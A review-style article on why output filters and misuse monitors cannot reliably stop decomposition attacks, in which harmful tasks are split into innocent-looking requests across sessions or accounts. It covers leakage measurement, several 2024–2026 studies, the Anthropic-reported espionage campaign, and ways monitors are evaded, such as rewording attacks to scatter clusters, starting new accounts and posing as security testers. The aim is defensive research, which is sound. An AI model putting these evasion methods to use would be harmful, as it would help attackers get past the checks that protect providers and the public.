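No current method produces watermarks that survive every possible edit, so a more drastic paraphrase might still remove the watermark. The formal theorem, in the paper's appendix, also requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key, a condition missing from the informal version in the main text. "There exists a model" therefore means a model with a planted trigger, and the result barely applies to a provider that rewrites its customers' prompts to a model trained without one.

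### Can judgment be separate from intelligence?

In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues concluded from these results that the intelligence of an aligned AI system cannot be separated from its judgment. In the published version, they moved this idea to an appendix and offer it as an interpretation. Their main conclusion is now that filtering requires about as much computing as the model itself, and access to the model's internals. They add that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability.

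The proofs show only that a fast filter that cannot see inside the model cannot guarantee safety for every possible model. The input theorem does not rule out a separate filter with as much computing power as the model. Gluch and colleagues say this too, but warn that attackers might be able to fool even that filter with inputs designed for it. The theorem also does not show how much a company should spend on safety overall, because it compares only the computation the model and filter use on a request.

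Ball and colleagues use their results to criticise a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could screen the work of less trustworthy systems. Bengio and his co-authors accept that this guard would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted system. One possible answer is that a system designed only to explain and assess may be a poor choice for carrying out tasks. The objection is weaker still for misuse, where the provider's main worry is the user rather than the model. The provider could use a second copy of its own model as the filter and accept the extra cost.

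### What the proofs leave open

A filter as strong as the model could open any time-lock that the model can open. Running one on every request would be expensive. Sending it only suspicious requests, the usual way to save money, would fail because a fast first filter that reads only text would find nothing suspicious in a locked prompt. Random checks would work better. If a provider checked a random 5% of requests with a filter that could open the locks, someone who sent 50 locked prompts would have a 92% chance of triggering at least one alarm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The provider could also keep prompts and examine them later, when no user is waiting for an answer. That would be too late to block the original answer, but the provider might still be able to block the next one.

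Another approach is to examine the model's internals. The model in the input theorem has to recover the hidden request before it can answer, so a monitor that could read the model's internal state at that moment would have access to the request. Ball and colleagues suggest that government auditors should have access to internals such as the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is less clear whether an auditor could find a secret mode by studying the weights, and the theorems do not settle this.

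The remaining option is to use evidence beyond the text. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and draw on methods such as access controls and user monitoring. Amer and colleagues prove that, for programs and agents, a monitor can prevent every harmful action and interfere with nothing else, provided that someone can specify the harmful actions exactly and the monitor can observe every action and stop it in time. Rice's theorem applies to filters because they have to predict what a program will do from its text, whereas a monitor watches the program run and doesn't need to predict anything.

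At the accounting firm, a monitor could block any transfer of client files to a server outside an approved list. It would allow the backup and stop the theft, even though the two requests are identical. This works only if the monitor controls every route the files could leave by.

It also works only when the harmful action happens somewhere the monitor can reach. If the harm comes from giving someone an answer, the monitor has to judge the text before delivering it, and the original difficulty returns. A provider can decide whether to give someone instructions for purifying a restricted chemical, but it cannot stop him from following them in a laboratory.

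## How can harmless answers add up to harm?

A filter that judges one answer at a time could get every judgment right and still let someone assemble something harmful. Many harmful tasks consist of parts that ordinary people also need, and each part on its own deserves an answer. Splitting a task into such parts and combining the answers is called decomposition. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a harmless project, in which someone building a robot asks about battery chemistry in one conversation, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. None of the questions has to mention a robot, and someone who read only one conversation would have no reason to suspect a larger project.

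### Parts that ordinary users need

The 2023 paper with the theorems about programs and codes also makes this argument in a general form. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where the e's are the pieces and S is the structure, meaning the way the pieces fit together. Any text can be broken up like this, if necessary into single letters, and a model that couldn't output letters would be useless. If a user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, the filter never receives the other pieces or the structure. Unlike the theorem about codes, this argument also covers filters that read the question and answer together, because each question can be as innocent as its answer.

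Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in his fiction. His robots are forbidden to harm people, but several of them can together poison someone if each performs a step that looks innocent.

The letter example also shows the argument's main limit. Someone who knows which letters to ask for, and in what order, already knows the text and learns nothing from the model. An attacker benefits only if he knows how the parts fit together and the parts contain information he lacks. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this has to be assessed case by case, but add that a user may also be able to learn from the model how the parts fit together.

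In principle, a provider could restrict the model to a fixed list of answers and check every combination. But even with only 1,000 permitted answers, there would be more than 8 trillion ways to choose five of them.

Blocking the parts also often does more harm than good. If 10,000 ordinary users ask a question for every attacker who needs the answer, the chance that a request is harmful is about 0.01%. That is far below the 1% threshold from the earlier example, so the filter should let it through. The same reasoning would let through every other part of the attacker's task. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which blocking a request may harm an innocent user and allowing it may give the attacker a piece he needs.

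However, because the attacker needs every part, the provider has to withhold only one. Blocking a part that almost nobody else wants does little harm to other users. If one in 50 people who ask for it is an attacker, the chance of harm is 2%, which is above the threshold. Making a chemical weapon probably involves several such parts, whereas a phishing campaign may involve none.

### Forcing an answer or inferring one

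*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) turns the argument into a way of measuring risk. It distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" tries to force the model to produce a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak. The attempt either succeeds or fails, and a filter can check for the output. An "inferential adversary" wants to know something, and succeeds to the extent that the model's answers make him more confident of the truth. He may never receive a forbidden output, so a model that nobody could jailbreak might still be useful to him.

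Suppose he gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p_before at the start and p_after once he has used the model. The leakage is

p_after × ln(p_after / p_before).

The logarithm measures the proportional rise in his confidence. By itself, it would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as equal, because both are ninefold and ln 9 is about 2.20. But the first attacker is now nearly sure of the answer, and the second still has almost no idea. Multiplying by p_after separates the two cases:

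- from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × 2.20 ≈ 1.98
- from 0.001 to 0.009, it is 0.009 × 2.20 ≈ 0.02.

To test this, the researchers used small language models as attackers, since they could directly read the probability a model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question. They drew on a public collection of questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, keeping 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 flagged when it received them directly. The protected model was Llama 3.1 70B, with that filter on its inputs and outputs. The attackers were two models about a tenth of its size, which typically asked it six questions of their own in each attempt. For comparison, the same small models tried an established jailbreaking method.

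| Small model and subject | Leakage, split questions | Leakage, jailbreak | Filter flags per attempt, split questions | Filter flags per attempt, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

If an attacker starts with no preference among a question's four options, a leakage of 0.95 would mean that his confidence in the correct option rose from 25% to about 81%. Split questions leaked more than jailbreaks in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. Split questions also triggered the filter less often, in at most about a third of attempts.

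These results date from 2024 and come from small models tested on fewer than 100 questions. Picking the right option from a list is also very different from carrying out a procedure in a laboratory. Some of the gain may have come from working through the problem in steps, which a small model could do without the larger model's answers.

### What a guarantee would cost

A provider that wanted a guarantee against inferential adversaries would have to keep the expected leakage from each exchange below a small amount, ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage over k separate conversations is then at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another.

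That extra term matters because two answers that each reveal nothing about a secret can reveal all of it when combined. Suppose a safe has a two-digit code. One person receives a random number from 0 to 99, and another receives the number that must be added to it to get the code, ignoring any hundreds. Either number alone leaves all 100 codes equally likely, but anyone with both can open the safe. The extra term is zero if the answers are independent once the secret is fixed, but a provider can't assume they are.

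The simplest defence in the paper is to answer only some of the time. If one answer could leak at most L, the provider gives the real answer with probability ε/L and otherwise returns a blank. Suppose L is 2, roughly the leakage in the first example above, and the provider wants to keep the total below 0.2 over ten questions. Even if the extra term is zero, ε has to be 0.02, so the model can answer only one question in 100. Wherever the provider applies this rule, the model also becomes 100 times less useful to innocent users. The limit holds only on average, so an attacker who happens to get a real answer still receives all the information in it.

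Another theorem limits every defence that meets the guarantee, even a cleverer one that might waste fewer answers. An innocent user can learn no more from a reply about her own question than the sum of ε, whatever part of the question the forbidden answer would leave open, and whatever the reply reveals about permitted conclusions. This hardly restricts a historian asking about medieval trade, because knowing how to make a nerve agent would tell her nothing about it. But a toxicologist's question may overlap so much with the attacker's that almost any answer useful to her would also help him.

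The theorem sets an upper limit on usefulness, but it doesn't predict how much usefulness any real filter gives up. To apply the guarantee, a provider would also need a list of the forbidden questions and a good idea of what attackers already know, which seems a lot to ask.

### A strong model and an unrestricted one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. An attacker can give the hard parts to a strong, well-guarded model and the harmful parts, which that model would refuse, to a weaker model that is free to download and doesn't refuse. The strong model never produces a harmful output, so even a perfect filter on it would have nothing to block.

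In one of their tests, the models had to write programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, succeeded in none of 300 cases because it refused. Llama 2 70B, an open model, succeeded in 2% because it usually lacked the ability. Together they succeeded in 43%. When Llama did every part of a split task itself, it succeeded in only 3%, so most of the gain came from Claude's work rather than the splitting.

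In a test on 130 hacking scripts, the open model Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 11% of the time alone and 22% with help from Opus. The benefit was smaller on the flawed programs, where Mixtral could already do much of the work alone and improved only from 25% to 31%. Claude wrote the tasks for both tests and GPT-4 graded the results, so the large gaps are more reliable than the exact percentages.

Harmless answers from a strong model can also be used to train another model to perform better on harmful tasks. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on a restricted model's harmless chemistry answers in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, then tested them on eight chemical-weapons tasks. For Llama 3.3 70B, the training closed 39% of the performance gap with a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on textbooks achieved little. A language model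 graded the written answers, and its judgment of which of two answers was better matched that of human experts 88% of the time. However, nobody tried the procedures in a laboratory.

In a separate comparison, limiting the attacker to harmless answers cut his gain by about a third, from 51% of the gap to 34%. But harmless answers from a newer, better model, Claude 4 Opus, closed 71% of the same gap, so improving the model made more difference than restricting the answers.

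In the same experiments, a demonstration system guarded by Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers refused 99.92% of the researchers' harmless chemistry questions. Yet the harmless answers it did give closed 49% of the gap, about as much as answers from an unguarded model (47%). The filter made the system much less useful while providing essentially no protection against this kind of attack.

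### Newer models

Splitting tasks still works on much more capable models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents on 253 harmful tasks, first whole and then in parts, with the conversation cleared between parts. Six of the agents, including those running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6% to 17% of the split ones. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, compared with 43% to 68% of the split ones. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in carrying out the work. A weak model with its refusal training removed did not refuse any of the whole tasks, but it completed none of them.

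The researchers chose tasks that were designed to be easy to split, so the results don't show how many harmful tasks in general can be split. Their method also kept incriminating details out of individual requests, so the figures reflect some concealment as well as requests that were truly innocent. But attackers do split tasks in practice. Kothamasu and colleagues cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers divided their operation into subtasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

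Liao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect better models to be more useful for this. They consider the probability that the answers to k permitted questions combine into something forbidden. For a given model, this probability differs from the corresponding probability for an ideal model of the training data by at most

√(kΔ/2),

where Δ measures how far the model's answers are from matching the data. As models improve, Δ shrinks, so they come closer to whatever danger already lies scattered through the data. If the ingredients aren't there, the theorem gives no reason to expect any.

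The bound is too loose to be of much practical use. Δ covers a whole answer, so an error of only 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. For five questions the bound is then about 3.5, which has no effect because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Their experiment used 600 harmful goals. The same model split the tasks and combined the answers each time, while the model that answered the questions varied. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to give more useful answers. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions but remained competitive with the other models, because a partial refusal can still contain something useful. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright and was less helpful to the attacker.

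### Is safety a property of the model?

In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that people could be identified in datasets without names by combining the seemingly harmless details that remained. Glukhov and colleagues treat such privacy attacks as a precedent for decomposition. In the 2024 essay with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan argued that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model.

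Besides phishing emails, the AI Snake Oil essay discusses disinformation. It cites research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did, so a model that refused to write anything false would still be useful to a propagandist. Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences where attackers use the outputs, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They admit that this shifts much of the burden to the rest of society.

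Readers objected to the essay in the comments on the newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. One argued that the essay confuses the claim that a model's properties can't ensure safety with the claim that they don't affect it. A law teacher pointed out that aircraft and medicines can also be misused, yet governments regulate their design. Another reader objected to the essay's emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available, and argued that a small marginal risk doesn't justify leaving a model unsafe.

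The first objection seems right, and the experiments support it. Weak models achieved little alone in several of the tests, so what an attacker could do depended heavily on the strong model's abilities. The strong model's restrictions also cut the gain by about a third in the chemistry experiment. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up well on one point: no restriction on the model can separate good uses of an answer from bad ones when both users need the same answer.

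They also played down the risk of biological weapons, because the information is already online and the hardest work takes place in a laboratory. The poor results from textbooks in the chemistry experiment suggest that a strong model's answers can add something to public information. None of these tests involved laboratory work, so they don't address that part of the argument.

Reviewing an account's history, as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, also helps against decomposition. If an attacker sends all the parts of a task from one account, the provider can judge them together.

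## What does a monitor gain by seeing more than one conversation?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to a group it believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers claimed to be security staff testing defences. Their software tracked progress and combined the results, so the full plan existed only on their side.

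Anthropic's report says "the sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection. Some of its evidence exists only in aggregate. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have typed. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, a sign that it was sorting stolen files. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this as stitching together evidence from separate sessions, though Anthropic's report does not explain how the company connected the accounts.

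The discovery came too late for the organisations the group had already entered. Anthropic said at the time that it was working on new ways to detect such distributed attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the same method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A defender therefore needs to know how much detection improves as a monitor sees more, and whether it improves early enough to matter.

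### One conversation

The easiest evidence to add is the rest of the conversation. At the accounting firm, the former employee's earlier questions about wealthy clients and access logs make his request for a copying script look much more suspicious. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how much such evidence helps. It uses 1,165 transcripts of agents working through tasks split into parts, half of them harmful, and another 582 in which harmless requests interrupt the harmful ones. The harmful tasks typically had about seven parts.

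They also asked when each monitor raised its first flag. In one of their examples, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be useless because nobody can recall the data. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful (here, message 25) and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal (message 68).

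The table gives results for four monitors, all running on Gemma 4. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns use thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
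| Current message | Agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation so far | Intent behind the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation so far | Agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages another model picked from the conversation | The passages | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the conversation raised recall by at least 15 percentage points. But even the best-timed monitor put its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful conversations, and nearly all the misplaced flags came too early. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found that they often fell on preparatory steps, and that in one case nothing harmful had happened.

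How much an early flag matters depends on what the provider does next. The limit on false positives protects harmless conversations, so an early flag on a real attacker does no harm if the provider only examines the session more closely.

For most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. But for a provider worried about its users, a refused request is still evidence about the person who made it.

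The timing results are less certain than the recall figures. A language model marked where each window opened, and when a different model repeated this on 40 transcripts, the two agreed on the exact message in 67.5% of them. The thresholds were also the ones that performed best on the test data. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share of split tasks flagged inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

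Rereading a growing conversation at every step takes a lot of compute. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built avoids most of that computation, but its running memory covers only one session.

### One user's history

An attacker can escape a monitor of this kind by starting a new conversation. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much that helps. They gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a firebomb, and counted an attempt as successful if the answers supplied at least half the items on a checklist. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts arrived in one prompt, 26% when they arrived one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. For two models, separating the parts made no meaningful difference.

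A provider can respond by keeping a history for each user. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite the case of a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Together the questions are alarming, at least in hindsight, although a hobby shooter might ask all three.

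Brown and colleagues first tested how well a filter that sees one prompt at a time could recognise parts of harmful biology questions. Llama Guard 3 reached an AUC of 0.60, barely better than guessing. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

They then considered a monitor that reads a user's most recent prompts, up to about 100. This works well if half of the prompts are harmful, but it fails if the user also asks many harmless questions, because those displace the harmful ones. Their alternative scores every prompt and keeps the 30 most suspicious in a buffer, however old they are. A language model reads those 30 together and decides whether to block the user. With this buffer, the AUC of Llama 3 70B rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The AUC of Llama Guard, which is specially trained, rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the buffer seems to need a model that can reason about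 its contents.

Suppose a user sends 400 prompts, of which 20 are harmful and evenly spread. A buffer of the last 30 prompts would include one or two harmful ones. A buffer of the 30 most suspicious prompts could include all 20, but only if the scoring were nearly perfect. With an AUC of 0.76, a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one 24% of the time, so the average harmful prompt would rank below about 91 of the 380 harmless ones, and many of the 20 would miss the buffer. Unrelated questions may be easier to rank than the ones in this test, but Brown and colleagues found that enough harmless prompts raised false positives for every classifier they tried.

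Current models can read very long inputs, so a seemingly simple option is to give the monitor every session. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on 26 attacks, each spread over roughly 20 to 40 sessions. In a harder version of the test, a second model rewrote the sessions that looked suspicious on their own, and most of them no longer did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout.

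| What the judge reads | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Rewritten attacks caught (of 26) | Difficult harmless cases flagged (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The full history | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 entries chosen by a ranking program | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The judge had room for the full history, which never took up more than 15% of the space available to the model. It caught five rewritten attacks that no single session revealed. But it missed six that it had caught when reading the sessions separately, probably because so much ordinary work surrounded the evidence. The test is small, so the buffer's lead of five or six attacks could be partly luck. The test also comes from one researcher at a security company, and some of the attacks are prompt injections rather than misuse by the user. Still, the result agrees with Brown and colleagues' finding that a monitor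 benefits more from a good selection of the history than from all of it.

Isak and Dressman object that nobody can make that selection reliably in advance. A login page looks harmless until the same user asks for an email that links to it. Their detector, Magnet, therefore keeps a checklist for each user instead of a set of messages. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads what the assistant produced and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet combines the sessions with a logical OR,

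V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ,

so a component counts as present if any session produced it. Suppose a phishing kit needs a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. Three sessions marked 100, 000 and 010 combine to 110, and the user has two of the three components. Magnet flags the user once the share passes a chosen threshold.

Magnet ignores the user's stated reason for a request. The espionage group told Claude that it was testing defences, and such a story is easy to invent, but an attacker needs the components themselves. The drawback is that a real security tester may collect the same components. Isak and Dressman would track intent as a separate signal that each organisation could weigh for itself.

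In a test on 336 histories, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that read the 20 messages most relevant to known attacks caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. About 95% of each detector's flags were correct. Most of the gain came from looking across sessions. If half the histories were attacks, as the balanced design suggests, Magnet caught only about five more than the 20-message detector.

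Magnet's advantage was clearer when the researchers filled the history with 25 copies of one session. The buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. The buffer's results fluctuated at smaller numbers of copies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A checklist that keeps every entry indefinitely can also wrongly flag long-term users. Suppose a web developer's work has a 1% chance per session of innocently producing each of the three phishing components. After 300 sessions, the chance that he has produced any particular one is about 95%, and the chance that he has produced all three is about 86%. Letting old entries expire would reduce these false alarms, but it would also help an attacker who spreads the work over a long period. Magnet can only detect attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and Isak and Dressman tested only two.

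All these methods assume that one account means one person. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so a monitor would have added their requests to the key owner's history. Attackers can also split their work among several of their own accounts, as the espionage group apparently did.

### Many accounts

The 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues deals with attacks in which every account sends only a harmless-looking part. Its monitor looks for requests that resemble one another, whoever sent them, and handles each new request in four steps:

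1. A standard monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system compares the embedding e with the centre c of each existing cluster of requests. It measures similarity by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, written e · c. If the best match is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
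4. If the request scored high, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has enough evidence for review when its highest scores together reach a set total and enough of them pass a minimum. Suppose the system reviews any request that scores above 0.8, and any cluster whose five highest scores are all above 0.3 and total at least 2. If five accounts send related requests that score 0.35, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, no single request would trigger a review, but the cluster would, because its scores total 2.1.

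Clusters also make the search fast enough for live traffic. If a million earlier transcripts fall into 5,000 clusters, the system makes 5,000 comparisons for a new request instead of a million. The delay stayed close to that of a standard monitor for about 99% of requests, while the rest waited for the language model.

To test the monitor, the researchers hid attacks on security puzzles in a large stream of ordinary agent conversations. A weak model planned each attack and gave the parts to GPT-5.2, which never received the overall goal. On a set of hard puzzles, the weak model solved none alone and 37% to 40% with this help.

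With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of the attacks, depending on its settings, and refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75.0% at a false-positive rate of 2.72%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% and the best standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

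As harmless traffic grows, both monitors catch much less, but the gap between them doesn't shrink in these figures, although Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows. A provider's real traffic could easily contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at 100 to one, a stream with 272 harmful conversations would include 27,200 harmless ones, and the monitor would interrupt about 400 of the harmless ones. Some of those would probably come from people with good reasons to ask similar questions, such as students working on the same security exercise.

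At a more sensitive setting in the heavier traffic, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks with 4.30% false positives. The standard monitor reached that detection rate only with 9.01% false positives. The stateful monitor also caught attacks earlier. The researchers' measure of delay, taken near the slow end of the range, fell about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps with the standard monitor to 25.4 with the stateful one. Part of that drop comes from catching more attacks, because the researchers counted a missed attack as if detection had taken its whole length, and the standard monitor in that comparison caught only 68.3%.

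Pramod and colleagues propose comparing monitors at a fixed false-positive rate and checking the timing of their flags. The comparison at 1.47% meets the first requirement, but the second is hard to apply here. The harm window depends on an agent committing to something harmful, and in a well-divided attack no single agent may ever do so. The attacker could combine the pieces on his own computer, where the provider cannot flag anything. Stopping such an attack in time may require an early flag that would count as a mistake within a single conversation.

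Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs and could inspect the monitor's scores and clusters as they worked. They found that changing the wording could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters and delay the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers made the monitor search several related clusters at once, remove duplicates and pass on only the most suspicious entries.

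The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it had not been designed to find, because people who write jailbreaks tend to reuse them with small changes, even after switching accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Adding text from the same conversation also helped, but the benefit levelled off after a few thousand tokens.

Brown and colleagues state that their monitor "does not solve distributed misuse". It works when the parts of an attack resemble one another closely enough to end up in the same clusters and harmless traffic doesn't swamp them. An attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the parts can still complete some of the work unnoticed.

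## What stays hidden from a provider that logs everything?

A provider that logs every request and answer, along with the account, time and network address behind each one, still doesn't know what happens to an answer after delivery, even with unlimited computing power to search its logs. If three accounts ask for three parts of a hacking tool, they may belong to three programmers doing ordinary work or to one person collecting the parts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Bowen Sun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University work out how much protection such a provider can offer and how many innocent requests it must refuse to do so.

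### Linked requests and combined answers

A monitor adds up evidence over a "linkable group", Sun and colleagues' term for requests that the provider can connect, for example because they came from one account. The harm depends on the "access coalition", whoever ends up with the answers. An attacker with three unconnected accounts is one coalition with three linkable groups. An office that shares a login is one linkable group, but its members may never exchange answers.

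Suppose a harmful program needs parts A, B and C, and three accounts each ask for a different part. The accounts might belong to one attacker who assembles the program on his own computer, or to three strangers who never share what they receive. The wording, order, timing and account details are the same in both cases, so a monitor receives the same input and makes the same decisions. If it allows all three requests, someone obtains the complete program only in the first case.

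Further analysis of the same log doesn't help, because classifier scores, embeddings, summaries, the model's activations and its answers all come from processing the requests, which are the same in both worlds. A better probe or a larger judge model might detect more reliably that a request supplies part A, but it couldn't identify who will combine A with B.

The argument proves that the log cannot settle which of the two worlds is real, but not that they are equally likely. If the three accounts opened within a minute of one another, an investigator would reasonably suspect a single owner, and Sun and colleagues let their monitor use clues of that kind. Their numerical results need the stronger assumption that, among all the requests for a given part, nothing visible gives any clue to which one came from the attacker.

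### The price of stopping an attack

Under that assumption, if the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest success rate to which any monitor can hold him is

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B and D both count matching benign requests, which are innocent requests for something a harmful task also needs. B is the average number the provider is willing to block during an attack. D is the number it would have to block to stop every harmful task on its list. A task fails if any one part is missing, so for each task the provider can block the part with the fewest matching benign requests. D is the sum of these minimum counts over all the tasks.

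No monitor can do better because the attacker's request looks like every other request for the same part. If there are c innocent requests for that part, a rule that blocks the attacker's request with probability r must also block rc innocent ones on average. Blocking the chosen part of every task would block D innocent requests. A provider that will accept blocking only B on average can choose at random before the attack, blocking the chosen part of every task with probability B/D and otherwise blocking nothing.

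The paper's simplest case has 91 harmful tasks with 365 parts in total, and one innocent person asks for each part. To stop every task, the provider must block one part of each, so D is 91 and it refuses 91/365, or about 25%, of the matching benign requests. If it will refuse only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%.

If the attacker can try each part twice, the same 1% limit leaves him with a success rate of about 98%, and the rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. This is partly because the provider counts every refusal of an innocent user toward the limit, and a monitor that keeps refusing an attacker's retries must also refuse innocent users' retries. If the limit instead applies to innocent users who never get an answer, the formula gives a success rate of 96% for any number of attempts.

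### When innocent users are recognisable

A provider can defend against misuse while refusing far fewer innocent requests if innocent users keep coming back. Suppose the requests for one part of the attacker's task mostly come from a few established security firms, while the attacker uses a new account. The provider can refuse the first request from any unfamiliar account and serve the firms as usual.

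Sun and colleagues calculated what share of 11,393 matching benign requests this rule would block. When the requests for each part came from one stable group, stopping every single-attempt attack meant blocking about 0.8% of the benign requests. When every innocent user also arrived on a new account, it meant blocking 17.5%. For random arrangements between these extremes, limiting blocked benign requests to 1% usually left attack success between 36% and 91%.

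Even in the favourable case, the rule is less effective when attackers can retry. Under the 1% limit, attack success rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Everyone the rule wrongly refuses is also a newcomer, which is a problem for a company that wants new customers.

### Testing ten policies

To test real monitors, the researchers began with 491 machine-written hacking tasks that commercial models refused when given the whole task. A local model, with its refusal training removed, split each task into smaller requests, sent them to a commercial model and tried to assemble the answers. With no monitor in place, it succeeded on 262 tasks and failed on the rest, so the success rates below apply only to tasks that someone can split successfully.

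The 11,393 benign requests cover the 91 tasks in which every part had at least ten such requests. Language models wrote the requests, and the researchers ran the code in the answers to check that it did the same job as the attacker's part. The researchers then repeatedly changed which request for each part counted as the attacker's, so that its wording couldn't identify it.

Of the ten policies, one did nothing, eight were monitors that a provider could build, and one had the researchers' list of which part each request supplied. A policy counted as usable if it blocked at most 1% of matching benign requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. The main test used 21 tasks and 2,491 matching benign requests. The table shows six of the policies with one attempt per part.

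| Policy | Attack success | Matching benign requests blocked | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clusters of similar requests | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Language model reading a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% | Yes |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | No |
| Comparison with a list of known parts | 93.9% | 1.42% | No |
| Exact knowledge of parts, counted across all users | 0% | 22.3% | No |

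No usable policy reduced the attack success rate by more than 2.4 percentage points. In a second test, on 23 tasks of unfamiliar kinds, the rate stayed at 99% or higher under the usable policies. The running-summary monitor cut the rate to 2.5% in that test, but only by blocking 65% of the matching requests.

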